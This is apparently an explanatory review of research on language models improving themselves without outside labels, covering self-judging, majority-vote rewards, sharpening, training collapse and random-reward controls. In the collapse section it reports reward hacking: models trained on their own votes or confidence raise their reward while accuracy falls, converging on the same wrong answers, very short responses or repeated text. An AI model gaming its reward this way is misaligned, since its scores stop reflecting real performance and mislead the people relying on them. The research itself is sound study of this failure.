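Suppose that a solver is right half the time on every question, and that its judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge keeps 40 of the 50 right ones and 15 of the 50 wrong ones. Of the 55 it keeps, 40 are right, which is 73%, so the gap is 23 points. In general, if the solver's accuracy is p and the judge accepts a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, accuracy after filtering is

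p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, b, is its *false-positive rate*. Filtering helps whenever the judge accepts a larger share of right answers, a, than of wrong ones, so even a poor judge can be useful. If a solver is right 50% of the time, a judge that accepts every right answer and 95% of the wrong ones would leave a set of answers that is 51% right.

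A solver that is already right 99% of the time can't gain more than one point, however good its judge is. Song and colleagues therefore also use a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible there:

gap_rel(f,g) = E_x[(A_g(x) − A(x)) / (1 − A(x))],

where A(x) is the solver's accuracy on question x before filtering and A_g(x) is its accuracy afterwards. In the example, the relative gap is 23 points out of a possible 50, or 45%.

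### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues used base models, which have only gone through *pretraining* (the long first stage of learning to predict text), so that later fine-tuning would not affect the results. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. For a quick verdict, the researchers used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". For a reasoned verdict, the model wrote a justification, followed by either a yes or no or a score from 1 to 10.

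With nearly every method, the smallest models had no gap on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, although they solved some of the problems. With reasoned scores, the relative gap rose steadily with pretraining compute, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that compute. The plain gap showed no such trend. Larger models leave less room for improvement, and their remaining mistakes are harder to spot. When Song and colleagues paired solvers and judges of different sizes, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the solver.

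These gaps were much smaller than the 23 points in the example. For the largest Qwen-2 model (72 billion parameters), the best single method gave a gap of 2.5 points, and keeping only answers that passed three different checks gave 3.7.

The same Qwen-2 model answered 41% of trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers changed that by less than one percentage point. This would be expected if judging an answer requires the same stored fact as giving it. For example, a model that hasn't stored a person's birthday has little to check a proposed date against.

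A sudoku grid is easier to check than to fill in, because checking only requires looking for repeated numbers, while filling it in can take a lot of trial and error. But on four-by-four puzzles, only the largest models were substantially better at checking answers than producing them. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the answers it accepted were right. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from checking their own answers. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pretraining data included examples of checking mathematics but not of checking sudoku.

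### What happens when the cycle repeats

Song and colleagues also ran the full cycle on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions, judged its answers, trained on the ones it accepted and started again. With reasoned verdicts, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four sizes. With quick verdicts, which they tried on the smallest model, it fell that far after one round. In the first round, the two smaller models' accuracy rose more than the gap predicted, because training also taught them to put their answers in the required format.

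In the example above, the gap can disappear after one round of training, when the solver is right 73% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are random, it again accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by 80/30, and accuracy goes from 50% to 73%, then 88%, then 95%. But if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer, the only wrong answers that survive training are ones it accepts. It therefore accepts everything the new solver writes, so the next round of filtering gains nothing and accuracy stays at 73%.

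In this second case, the judge gives every answer the same verdict as before, but its balanced accuracy falls from 75% on the old solver's answers to 50% on the new solver's because its false-positive rate rises from 30% to 100%. Real judges fall somewhere between the two cases. The quick collapse of the gap suggests that language models are nearer the second, and that the updated model had not improved enough as a judge to catch the remaining errors. Compilers and proof checkers are less exposed to this problem because their verdicts don't come from the model's weights.

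Filtering can also lose right answers. If the judge rejects the right answer to a question and accepts a wrong one, training teaches the solver to stop giving the right one. Song and colleagues tested for this by counting the questions on which at least one of k attempts succeeded. When k was small, the count rose from round to round, as expected if the solver is improving. When k was large, the count fell, so the solver could no longer answer, even in many attempts, some questions it had occasionally got right before. They suggest that the models could not recognise rare correct answers. Researchers who study sharpening, where the score is the model's own confidence, are concerned about a similar loss of variety.

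### Better answers from an unchanged judge

A generation–verification gap explains how a model's answers can get better, but not how its judging can. The filtered answers are better because of distinctions the judge could already make. Training carries those distinctions over to the solver, after which there is no gap left to use.

In *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer reasoning questions, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The reward was the copy's verdict on whether each answer was correct. Average accuracy on 12 tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%, and none of this gain could have come from better judging because the judge never changed. When they used the true answers as the reward instead, average accuracy was 43.9%, so the frozen judge produced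 a little under half the gain that correct labels did.

Even that may overstate the judge's contribution. One task asks whether a given person is telling the truth, a yes-or-no question. Training with the frozen judge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.9%, about the level of random guessing, while training with true answers raised it to 72.2%. A model that scores below 50% on such questions may be failing to give a clear yes or no, and learning to give one would raise its accuracy without improving its reasoning.

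Pang and colleagues explain their result by saying that evaluating text is simpler for a language model than generating it. To show this, they asked models to write a sentence using a given set of words, and then to say whether the sentence had used them all correctly. Human readers supplied the ground truth. The smallest of three models wrote a correct sentence 27% of the time and judged correctly 42% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because a judge that rejected every sentence would have been right 73% of the time. A judge with 42% accuracy might accept all the right sentences and 79% of the wrong ones, and filtering would then raise accuracy from 27% to 32%. Or it might accept 67% of both, and filtering would do nothing. Distinguishing these cases requires the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, or the gap itself.

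### Judging facts

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on sentences that stated them. They then asked each model to produce each fact ("What is the cure?") and to accept or reject a proposed answer. The training data contained no such questions.

Every model learned to judge answers before it learned to give them, though with enough training its ability to give them usually caught up. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models soon could no longer produce the invented facts but still recognised many of them. The commercial models GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. They could neither recall nor recognise facts with very little coverage, such as old lottery numbers. They could recognise but not recall somewhat better-covered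 facts, and could do both for well-covered ones, such as recent stock index prices.

This seems to contradict the finding that there is almost no gap on trivia. The main difference is probably that Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas Song and colleagues had each model judge its own. As Davidson and colleagues point out, "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London" is. A model's own wrong answers were plausible enough for it to generate, so it may be able to reject wrong answers supplied by someone else and still be unable to filter out its own.

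Their last experiment bears on whether a judge improves along with its solver. They took models that had learned a fact and trained them on sentences giving a different answer. The models then produced the new answer when asked for one, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. The training sentences never stated that the old answer was now wrong. Similarly, in self-training, a solver might move from a wrong answer to a right one while its judge continued to accept both.

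### How the judge itself might gain

A judge could still improve without outside labels, for example by learning from its own slower work, as Samuel's checkers evaluator did. A developer would train the judge's quick verdicts to match the ones it reaches after reasoning. The gain would be limited, because this training wouldn't be expected to make the quick verdicts more accurate than the slow ones. A second round would help only if the training also improved the slow verdicts.

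The slow, reasoned verdicts also have to be better than the quick ones, and the evidence for this is mixed. In Song and colleagues' mathematics tests, reasoned verdicts gave a positive gap for every medium-sized and large model, while quick verdicts did so for only some. But for the Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, quick verdicts gave a gap of 5.3 points and reasoned scores only 2.8. This comparison is not quite even, because the two filters kept different shares of the answers. Keeping only answers that passed both filters gave a gap of 7.7 points. The two kinds of verdict evidently make different mistakes, so a judge trained on their combination might do better than one trained on either alone, though Song and colleagues did not train such a judge.

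Alternatively, skill at solving may carry over to judging, because a judge that can solve a problem has its own answer to compare with the one in front of it. Models that saw only plain statements of the invented facts learned to judge answers about them, which gives this idea some support. But those statements were new information from outside, as was much of what the larger judges in Song and colleagues' pairings had learned in pretraining. Pang and colleagues provide evidence from a closed loop. When they trained on a larger collection of tasks, with the frozen copy still supplying the rewards, the model got better at both answering and evaluating on tasks it had not seen. Judging improved there as a by-product of solving, though the models were small.

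### A test on research proposals

If skill at solving problems carried over to judging in general, the strongest models should be good judges of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements two at a time and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs that a researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

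The models, released between late 2025 and mid-2026, scored between 41% and 60%. With so few pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, and only the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was narrowly distinguishable from chance. The newer models are generally better solvers than the older ones, but apart from Fable 5, they seem little better at judging proposals.

More reasoning helped only one of the five models that Baig and colleagues tested at different levels of effort. Fable 5 went from 48% at low effort to 60% at the highest, and it made a similar gain when it scored proposals one at a time. Training Fable 5's quick verdicts to match its slow ones may therefore improve them, but the other four models' slow verdicts weren't consistently better than their quick ones.

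Some of the errors came from applying the wrong standard. Each proposal answered a question about a research problem, and the models often focused on how well it did so, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from view, accuracy on pairs that shared a question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. The models' preferences also shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the proposals swapped places. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (October 2026) likewise reports that small changes to a test's setup can produce very different verdicts on novelty. A judge could improve by correcting such errors without learning anything new about research.

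The test may also have been unusually hard for models because of how Baig and colleagues produced the proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and in several rounds a model picked the best of a batch, so proposals with flaws that a model could easily see were less likely to remain. The researchers then found large differences in quality among those that did. Models that score low on these pairs may therefore be better at judging randomly chosen proposals.

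The ground truth in *TASTE* is also less certain than the answer to a sum. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A reader on LessWrong objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had used little text and no web search. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that the most common identifiable cause of disagreement was different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, but nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

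Models do much better when they can see results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with less than half the computing they had used for experiments, though the margin of error was wide. The leading models' advantage in this kind of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores doubled only about every 15 months. A model that misjudged an idea could find out from the next experiment, whereas the judges of the safety proposals had only the text.

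## Training a model on its own majority answer

A model can also mark its own answers by voting instead of using a judge. It answers the same question many times, and any answer that matches the most common one counts as correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that training on these votes should help as long as voted answers are better than single ones, which is another form of the generation–verification gap. Researchers mostly use the method on mathematics, where a program can compare final answers. But a judge's verdict is also an answer, so a developer could reward a judge for agreeing with its own majority verdict.

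### Voting as a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls its method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without their answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions. A short program finds the most common final answer and gives a reward of 1 to every solution that reached it and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely, and the cycle repeats with new solutions.

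Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the 500 problems of MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Training on MATH-500 with the true answers worked only slightly better than training on the majority answers.

Some of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics and may come from the model learning to stop and state its answer. Zuo and colleagues also trained a smaller model separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. Before training, it solved 26% of the easiest problems, a lower share than at any other level except the hardest, and its solutions to them averaged 2,339 tokens (words or parts of words) against a limit of 3,072. It may have been rambling or running out of space. After training, it solved 71% of the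 easiest problems, and its solutions averaged 624 tokens. On the hardest level, accuracy rose from 22% to 39%.

Early in training on AIME, the model's most common answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. A wrong solution correctly gets 0 even when the most common answer is also wrong, as long as the two differ. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Lucky hits were frequent because the model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. The 92% is less impressive given that the model was right about 13% of the time. A rule that gave every solution 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing.

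If a judge chooses between two verdicts and its majority verdict on a question is wrong, each wrong verdict earns 1 and each right verdict earns 0, so every reward for that question is wrong.

### When a vote beats a single answer

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each of nine independent votes is right with probability p. The majority is right if at least five votes are, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for this, which for nine votes is

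P(majority right) = Σ_{k=5}^{9} C(9,k) p^k (1 − p)^{9−k},

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k votes out of nine. If p is 60%, the majority is right 73% of the time. If p is 40%, it is right 27% of the time. Voting moves each question further in the direction it already leaned.

The average gain therefore depends on how many questions have p above 50%. If three-quarters of the questions have p = 60% and the rest have p = 40%, voting raises average accuracy from 55% to 62%. If the two kinds are equally common, accuracy stays at 50%. If only a quarter of the questions have p = 60%, accuracy falls from 45% to 38%.

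The formula's assumption of independence holds here, at least for a fixed question, because the votes are separate random draws from one model. This reasoning doesn't cover votes from different models or on different versions of a question. The nine votes share the model's leaning on that question, and taking more votes doesn't change it.

Voting can help one judge much more than another with the same accuracy. A judge with a 60% chance of being right on every question would almost always be right with enough votes. Voting does nothing for a judge that always gives the same verdict on a question and is right on 60% of questions. A developer could tell these two apart by checking how often each changes its verdict when asked the same question again. But a judge with a 40% chance of being right on every question would change its verdict as often as the one with a 60% chance, and voting would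 make it worse. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still described the field as lacking a formal framework for when majority-vote labels are reliable.

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half the votes if the wrong votes are spread across different answers. This makes voting well suited to numerical problems. The vote also discards information, as *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out using a form of the data processing inequality. For example, an answer that wins by 33 votes to 31 gets the same label as one that wins by 64 to 0.

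### The sharpening account

Voting at the time of use means paying for many answers to get one. Training on the votes is an attempt to get the same quality from a single answer, and Huang and colleagues describe self-training in general in these terms. They define sharpening using a *self-reward*, r_self(y|x), which is the model's own certainty about a response y to a prompt x. A fully sharpened model gives the response with the highest self-reward:

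π̂(x) ≈ arg max_y r_self(y|x).

In the sharpening theorems, the self-reward is log π(y|x), the logarithm of the probability that the original model gives to the whole response. A model can gain from its own probabilities because it writes one word at a time, and choosing the most likely word at each step need not produce the most likely response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means there is no known method that is always fast. A sharpened model stores the results of that search in its weights, much as AlphaGo Zero's network stores the results of searching through moves.

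Sharpening improves accuracy only if likelier responses tend to be better. Huang and colleagues tested this without training by drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the likeliest. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the likeliest word at each step. The original model must also give good responses enough probability, a condition they call *coverage*. A method that fine-tunes on the best sample can't use a response it never draws, and it needs about a thousand samples to draw one with a probability of one in a thousand. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can get around this limit in some cases.

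He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what sharpening does under majority voting. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer. The usual training objective rewards agreement with the vote but penalises moving away from the current model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training fully optimised this objective for one vote, the new probability would be

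p′ = p e^{1/β} / (p e^{1/β} + 1 − p).

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^{1/β}, whether or not that answer is correct. With β = 1, an answer that starts with probability 0.40 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and then 0.93 over three rounds. If the majority answer is right, accuracy on that question rises from 40% to 93%. If it is wrong and the right answer starts at 30%, accuracy falls to about 3%.

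In practice, each training step goes only part of the way to this optimum. He et al. prove that p still converges to 1 if the majority answer never changes and each step covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum. Near the end, the probability of other answers shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step. The final model still writes varied solutions, but only ones that lead to the original majority answer, in the same relative proportions as before. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had stated a similar result for the case where the most likely answer stays the same.

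The theorem's first assumption is that the majority answer stays the same during training, so it doesn't rule out that training could correct a wrong majority. He et al. checked this assumption on four problems, training on each one alone with 1,024 solutions per step. The most common answer never changed, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. But ordinary training on many problems updates the same weights, so an update for one problem can change the majority answer on another.

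### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. Early on, the vote-trained model matched and sometimes beat the other on three sets of competition problems. As training continued, the vote-trained model's solutions agreed with one another more and more, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking.

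The researchers varied the sampling temperature (how random the model's choices are), the number of solutions per vote, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and the number of updates between rounds of sampling. Changing these settings affected when the model collapsed but almost never prevented it, and a run that combined the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. The model collapsed sooner when more solutions were used per vote. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 solutions per problem and within 220 with 16, but with eight or fewer it completed one pass through the dataset without collapsing. A larger vote identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so the model converges on that answer faster.

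Four other rewards use the model's confidence in place of a vote. *Self-certainty* measures how far the model's next-word probabilities are from uniform, averaged over the response. Two reward low *entropy*. One measures how concentrated those probabilities are at each step, and the other averages the log-probabilities of the words the model wrote. The last is the probability of the whole response.

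The rewards failed in different ways. Under majority voting and self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly. The whole-response probability drove the model towards very short answers, because a product of many probabilities is small. If every word has a probability of 0.9, a 10-word response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-word response one of about 0.00003. Averaging over words removes this advantage of short responses, but under both entropy rewards the model learned to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. (When He and colleagues had a model explicitly check answers to arithmetic puzzles, training held up better.)

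Other experiments found similar failures. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that every model trained on votes or self-certainty eventually failed in long training, except a mathematics-specialised Qwen model trained on majority votes in mathematics. *Co-rewarding* (2025) tested models before and after they collapsed in mathematics training. Models that collapsed under confidence rewards also scored lower on coding and general-knowledge tests. Models that collapsed under majority voting scored about the same on those tests as before, and their mathematical reasoning still looked orderly. They had probably just learned to put the same wrong answer at the end.

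Whether the model collapsed depended on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 128 or fewer but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of one competition test was also safe, which may be why test-time training had looked so successful. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model had moved about half as far from the original as it had after training on 512, by a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

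### Gains on problems outside the training set

To see whether training corrected errors or only strengthened existing preferences, He and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on each of 25 randomly chosen problems, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong. In two it changed from wrong to right, and in one from right to wrong. This is close to what the sharpening account predicts.

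Their next results are harder to explain. They again trained copies of the model on one problem at a time, using six problems for which the model's most confident solutions were mostly wrong. On two problems that were not used in training, the model went from wrong to right. They then chose 32 training problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. During training, the most common answer was correct on only one or two problems in a few early steps, and later on none. The model still improved on two competition tests.

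He and colleagues think this could still be only sharpening. Training may teach the model a general habit of committing to whichever answer it already favours. That would raise accuracy on any unseen problem where the favoured answer is right, even if all the training examples were wrong. The two unseen problems fit this explanation well. The same two had changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment, where the model's most confident solution to each was usually correct. More confidence was therefore likely to help on those problems whatever the model trained on.

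If this explanation is right, training should make single answers more accurate but leave the accuracy of a majority vote unchanged, since a vote already selects the model's most common answer. He and colleagues' own results don't fit this explanation. On one set of competition problems, a majority vote over 1,024 solutions from the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time. After the model was trained on its votes, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time. If training had only made the model give its original most common answers more consistently, its accuracy could not have exceeded 50.8% by more than chance. However, the model was trained on the same problems it was tested on, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to new ones.

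Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this on new problems. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on majority votes and tested it on MATH-500, which shared almost no problems with the training set. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points, while the accuracy of the majority of 64 answers rose by 2.6, so most of the gain was sharpening, but not quite all. Of the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong majority at the start, and 13 of those had a right one after training. That is about three times as many as would change if the original model voted again. Very few of the right majorities became wrong.

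Wilson and colleagues explain these corrections by looking at a whole batch of problems. Each training step adds up the changes computed from 256 problems and applies the total to the shared weights. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem, and the combined effect of many wrong labels depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction.

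Random errors don't. Suppose that each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, is flipped with probability ε. The expected reward is then

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

The algorithm compares each solution with the average of its group, so the constant ε cancels, leaving the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 30% of the rewards flipped, the expected update is 40% as large but points in the same direction.

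Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the cosine between each update and the update from true labels. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left it at about 1. But when they flipped the same share by a rule, choosing the longest correct and the shortest incorrect solutions, the cosine fell to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true-label update. Majority voting's errors had the same effect as random ones, with a cosine of about 1 in all five models they examined, after correction for sampling noise.

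A model can correct its answer to one problem by training on its majority answers to other problems. The data processing inequality allows this because the model's original weights contain more information than its original majority answers. The designers also contribute the assumption that the most common answer is right often enough for the errors to cancel out.

That assumption may be less safe for judges. A judge that prefers longer responses makes the same kind of mistake on question after question, and voting preserves it. The damage depends on the bias. In Wilson and colleagues' tests, a reward based on length alone produced an update with a cosine of −0.42 with the true-label update, but an off-the-shelf reward model, which scores responses by learned preferences, still reached 0.98.

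True labels also had an advantage that the cosines don't explain. Training on them raised the accuracy of the majority answer out of 64 by 9.9 points on MATH-500, compared with 2.6 points for training on votes, and doubling the batch size did not close the gap. The errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than random errors would. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for a few steps. It was from the Qwen family, and some Qwen models improve even with random rewards.

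### How problems pull one another to the same answer

Small shared errors could matter much more in long training. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, published in October, proposes that they explain why collapse depends on the number of problems. Ding's model has N yes/no problems. The log-odds that the model answers "yes" to problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv,

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all of them, and λ sets how strongly v affects each one. In a language model, v could be a preference for a certain number or for short answers.

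With three votes per problem, the average push on z is F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of "yes". The push is towards "yes" when p is above one-half and towards "no" when it is below. Training then follows

dz_i/dt = (η/N) F(z_i) + ηλ²⟨F⟩,

where η is the step size and ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all the problems. The first term is ordinary sharpening, and it gets slower as N grows because each problem comes up less often. The second term is the pull of the shared parameter, which every problem trains, so it doesn't slow down.

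Suppose half the problems lean towards "yes" at 62% and half towards "no" at 62%. Their pushes cancel, so v stays where it is. If random noise in the votes then shifts every problem slightly towards "yes", the "yes" problems become more decided and push harder, while the "no" problems become less decided and push less. The net push moves v further towards "yes", and the shift keeps growing while p is between about 21% and 79%. Outside that range, a shared shift shrinks.

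The outcome depends on whether the problems settle on their own answers before the shared shift overwhelms them. More problems means slower settling, so there is a critical number,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial noise, F(a) is the push at the problems' starting confidence a, and F* is the push at the edge of the undecided range. Doubling λ cuts the critical number to about a quarter.

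Ding simulated this with λ = 0.1, the 62% starting point and majorities that were right on 80% of the problems. The critical number was about 540. Accuracy stayed near 80% below it, but above it the reward rose to almost 1 while accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended up with the same answer. The critical number is close to the range in which He and colleagues' model began to collapse, but that is not evidence for the theory, since Ding chose λ rather than measuring it in a language model.

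Better evidence comes from a small neural network that Ding trained to predict whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. An ordinary version of the network, trained on its own votes, collapsed more often as the number of problems grew. Ding then built a version in which swapping the two halves of the input always reversed the verdict, so that no parameter could push every verdict the same way. This version never collapsed. When Ding added a shared parameter back, the network collapsed again, and did so more often as the parameter's influence grew.

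Predicting collapse was less successful. Forecasts based on the network before it was trained on votes ranked the runs by risk fairly well, but they were right about whether collapse was likely in only 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation of He and colleagues' result.

Ding also tried a bonus for giving "yes" and "no" equally often across the batch, which would be a natural remedy for a judge. In the simulations, the bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the network, it kept the verdicts balanced, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network had learned another rule that split the inputs evenly but was unrelated to the sums.

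## Testing whether the ability was there before training

When a model gets more answers right after training, it may have learned something new, or it may be using an old ability more often. The sharpening theorems describe the second possibility under idealised conditions. To see what happens in practice, researchers have replaced the reward with noise and compared trained models with untrained ones that get many more attempts. Most of these experiments test solvers, and we can learn almost nothing about judges from one of the most popular tests.

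### Training on random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with five different rewards. The first gave 1 to correct answers, and the second gave 1 to answers that matched the untrained model's majority answer. The third, a format reward, gave 1 to any response that put something in the final-answer box. The fourth, a random reward, gave each response 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fifth used only problems on which the majority answer was wrong, and rewarded solutions that reached that wrong answer.

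The untrained model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems. Training on correct answers raised this by 29.1 points, majority answers by 27.1, wrong answers by 24.1, coin flips by 21.4 and the format reward by 13.8. The gain from coin flips was about four-fifths as large as the gain from majority answers. Without that comparison, a researcher would probably have given the majority votes far too much credit.

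Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from the random and wrong rewards, or got worse. Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 61% of the time when it wrote code and 28% when it didn't. Rewarding coin flips, wrong answers or format made the code more frequent, in most cases raising it to about 90% of solutions or more. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence cut one Llama model's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%, because that model lacked the skill. Code is only part of the explanation. When the researchers withheld the reward from any solution containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward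 still helped on MATH-500.

Rewards assigned by coin flip can strengthen any habit, which is surprising because the algorithm compares each response with its group's average, so random rewards should weaken a habit as often as they strengthen it. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a rule that keeps training stable. Once a word's probability has risen by more than a set proportion, say 20%, the algorithm stops raising it but can still lower it. A word with a probability of 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12, but a word with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because its probability would have to be 1.08. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely words more than likely ones. Without clipping, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance. Shao and colleagues kept this explanation in their revised version of February 2026, but others dispute it. *Exploration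 vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the effect of clipping is too small, and that strong models do better under random rewards because they write fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance.

The model may also be recalling memorized test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make the model retrieve stored answers. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, are consistent with this. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

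Memorised answers can't be the full explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems to train copies of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its pretraining. An early copy gained almost nothing, even from correct rewards. A copy from the end of the main stage started at 2.5% accuracy and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from rewards assigned by coin flip. A copy saved soon afterwards, when the developers had switched to more selective data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from coin-flip rewards.

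Mao and colleagues prove that these rewards carry no information about correctness, so training would have gone the same way with a different answer key. But the effect varied widely. Four of the eight runs accounted for nearly all of the 26.8-point gain, and other copies from the later stage had average effects as low as a loss of 11.8 points. Telling a good run from a bad one required the answers, and picking the best of eight takes up to three bits of outside information.

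If coin-flip rewards produce most of a gain, the gain didn't depend on the labels, and the model must have been close to having the ability already. A failure with coin-flip rewards is harder to interpret. The copy that started at 2.5% needed correct rewards, but Mao and colleagues think it already had the relevant knowledge and couldn't yet readily use it. For a judge trained in a closed loop, coin-flip rewards would be a good control, because any improvement they produce can't have come from the judge's own verdicts.

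### Giving the untrained model more attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether untrained models could solve the same problems as trained ones if they had enough attempts. Like Song and colleagues, they used the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, a measure known as *pass@k*. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

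1 − (1 − p)^k.

A problem that the model solves 1% of the time would therefore yield a correct answer within 256 attempts 92% of the time.

The trained models in this study had learned from correct answers or program tests, which are far better rewards than a closed loop provides. They beat the untrained models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the untrained models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new ones, and had lost some rare ones.

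They also checked that the test could detect new abilities. A model trained on solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its untrained version at every number of attempts. To see whether the untrained models were only guessing, they read the solutions to the hardest problems in one set. The untrained model had at least one valid solution to 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, and the trained model to 23 of 25.

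Even if the untrained model can produce a right answer once in 1,024 attempts, picking it out still takes about ten bits of information. In Yue and colleagues' study, the answer key supplied those bits. A closed loop has to get them from the model's own judging, so a high pass@k doesn't mean the loop could reach the same answers.

One reply was that the training runs had been too short and too narrow. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that one group that made this argument saw new patterns of reasoning after training, but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

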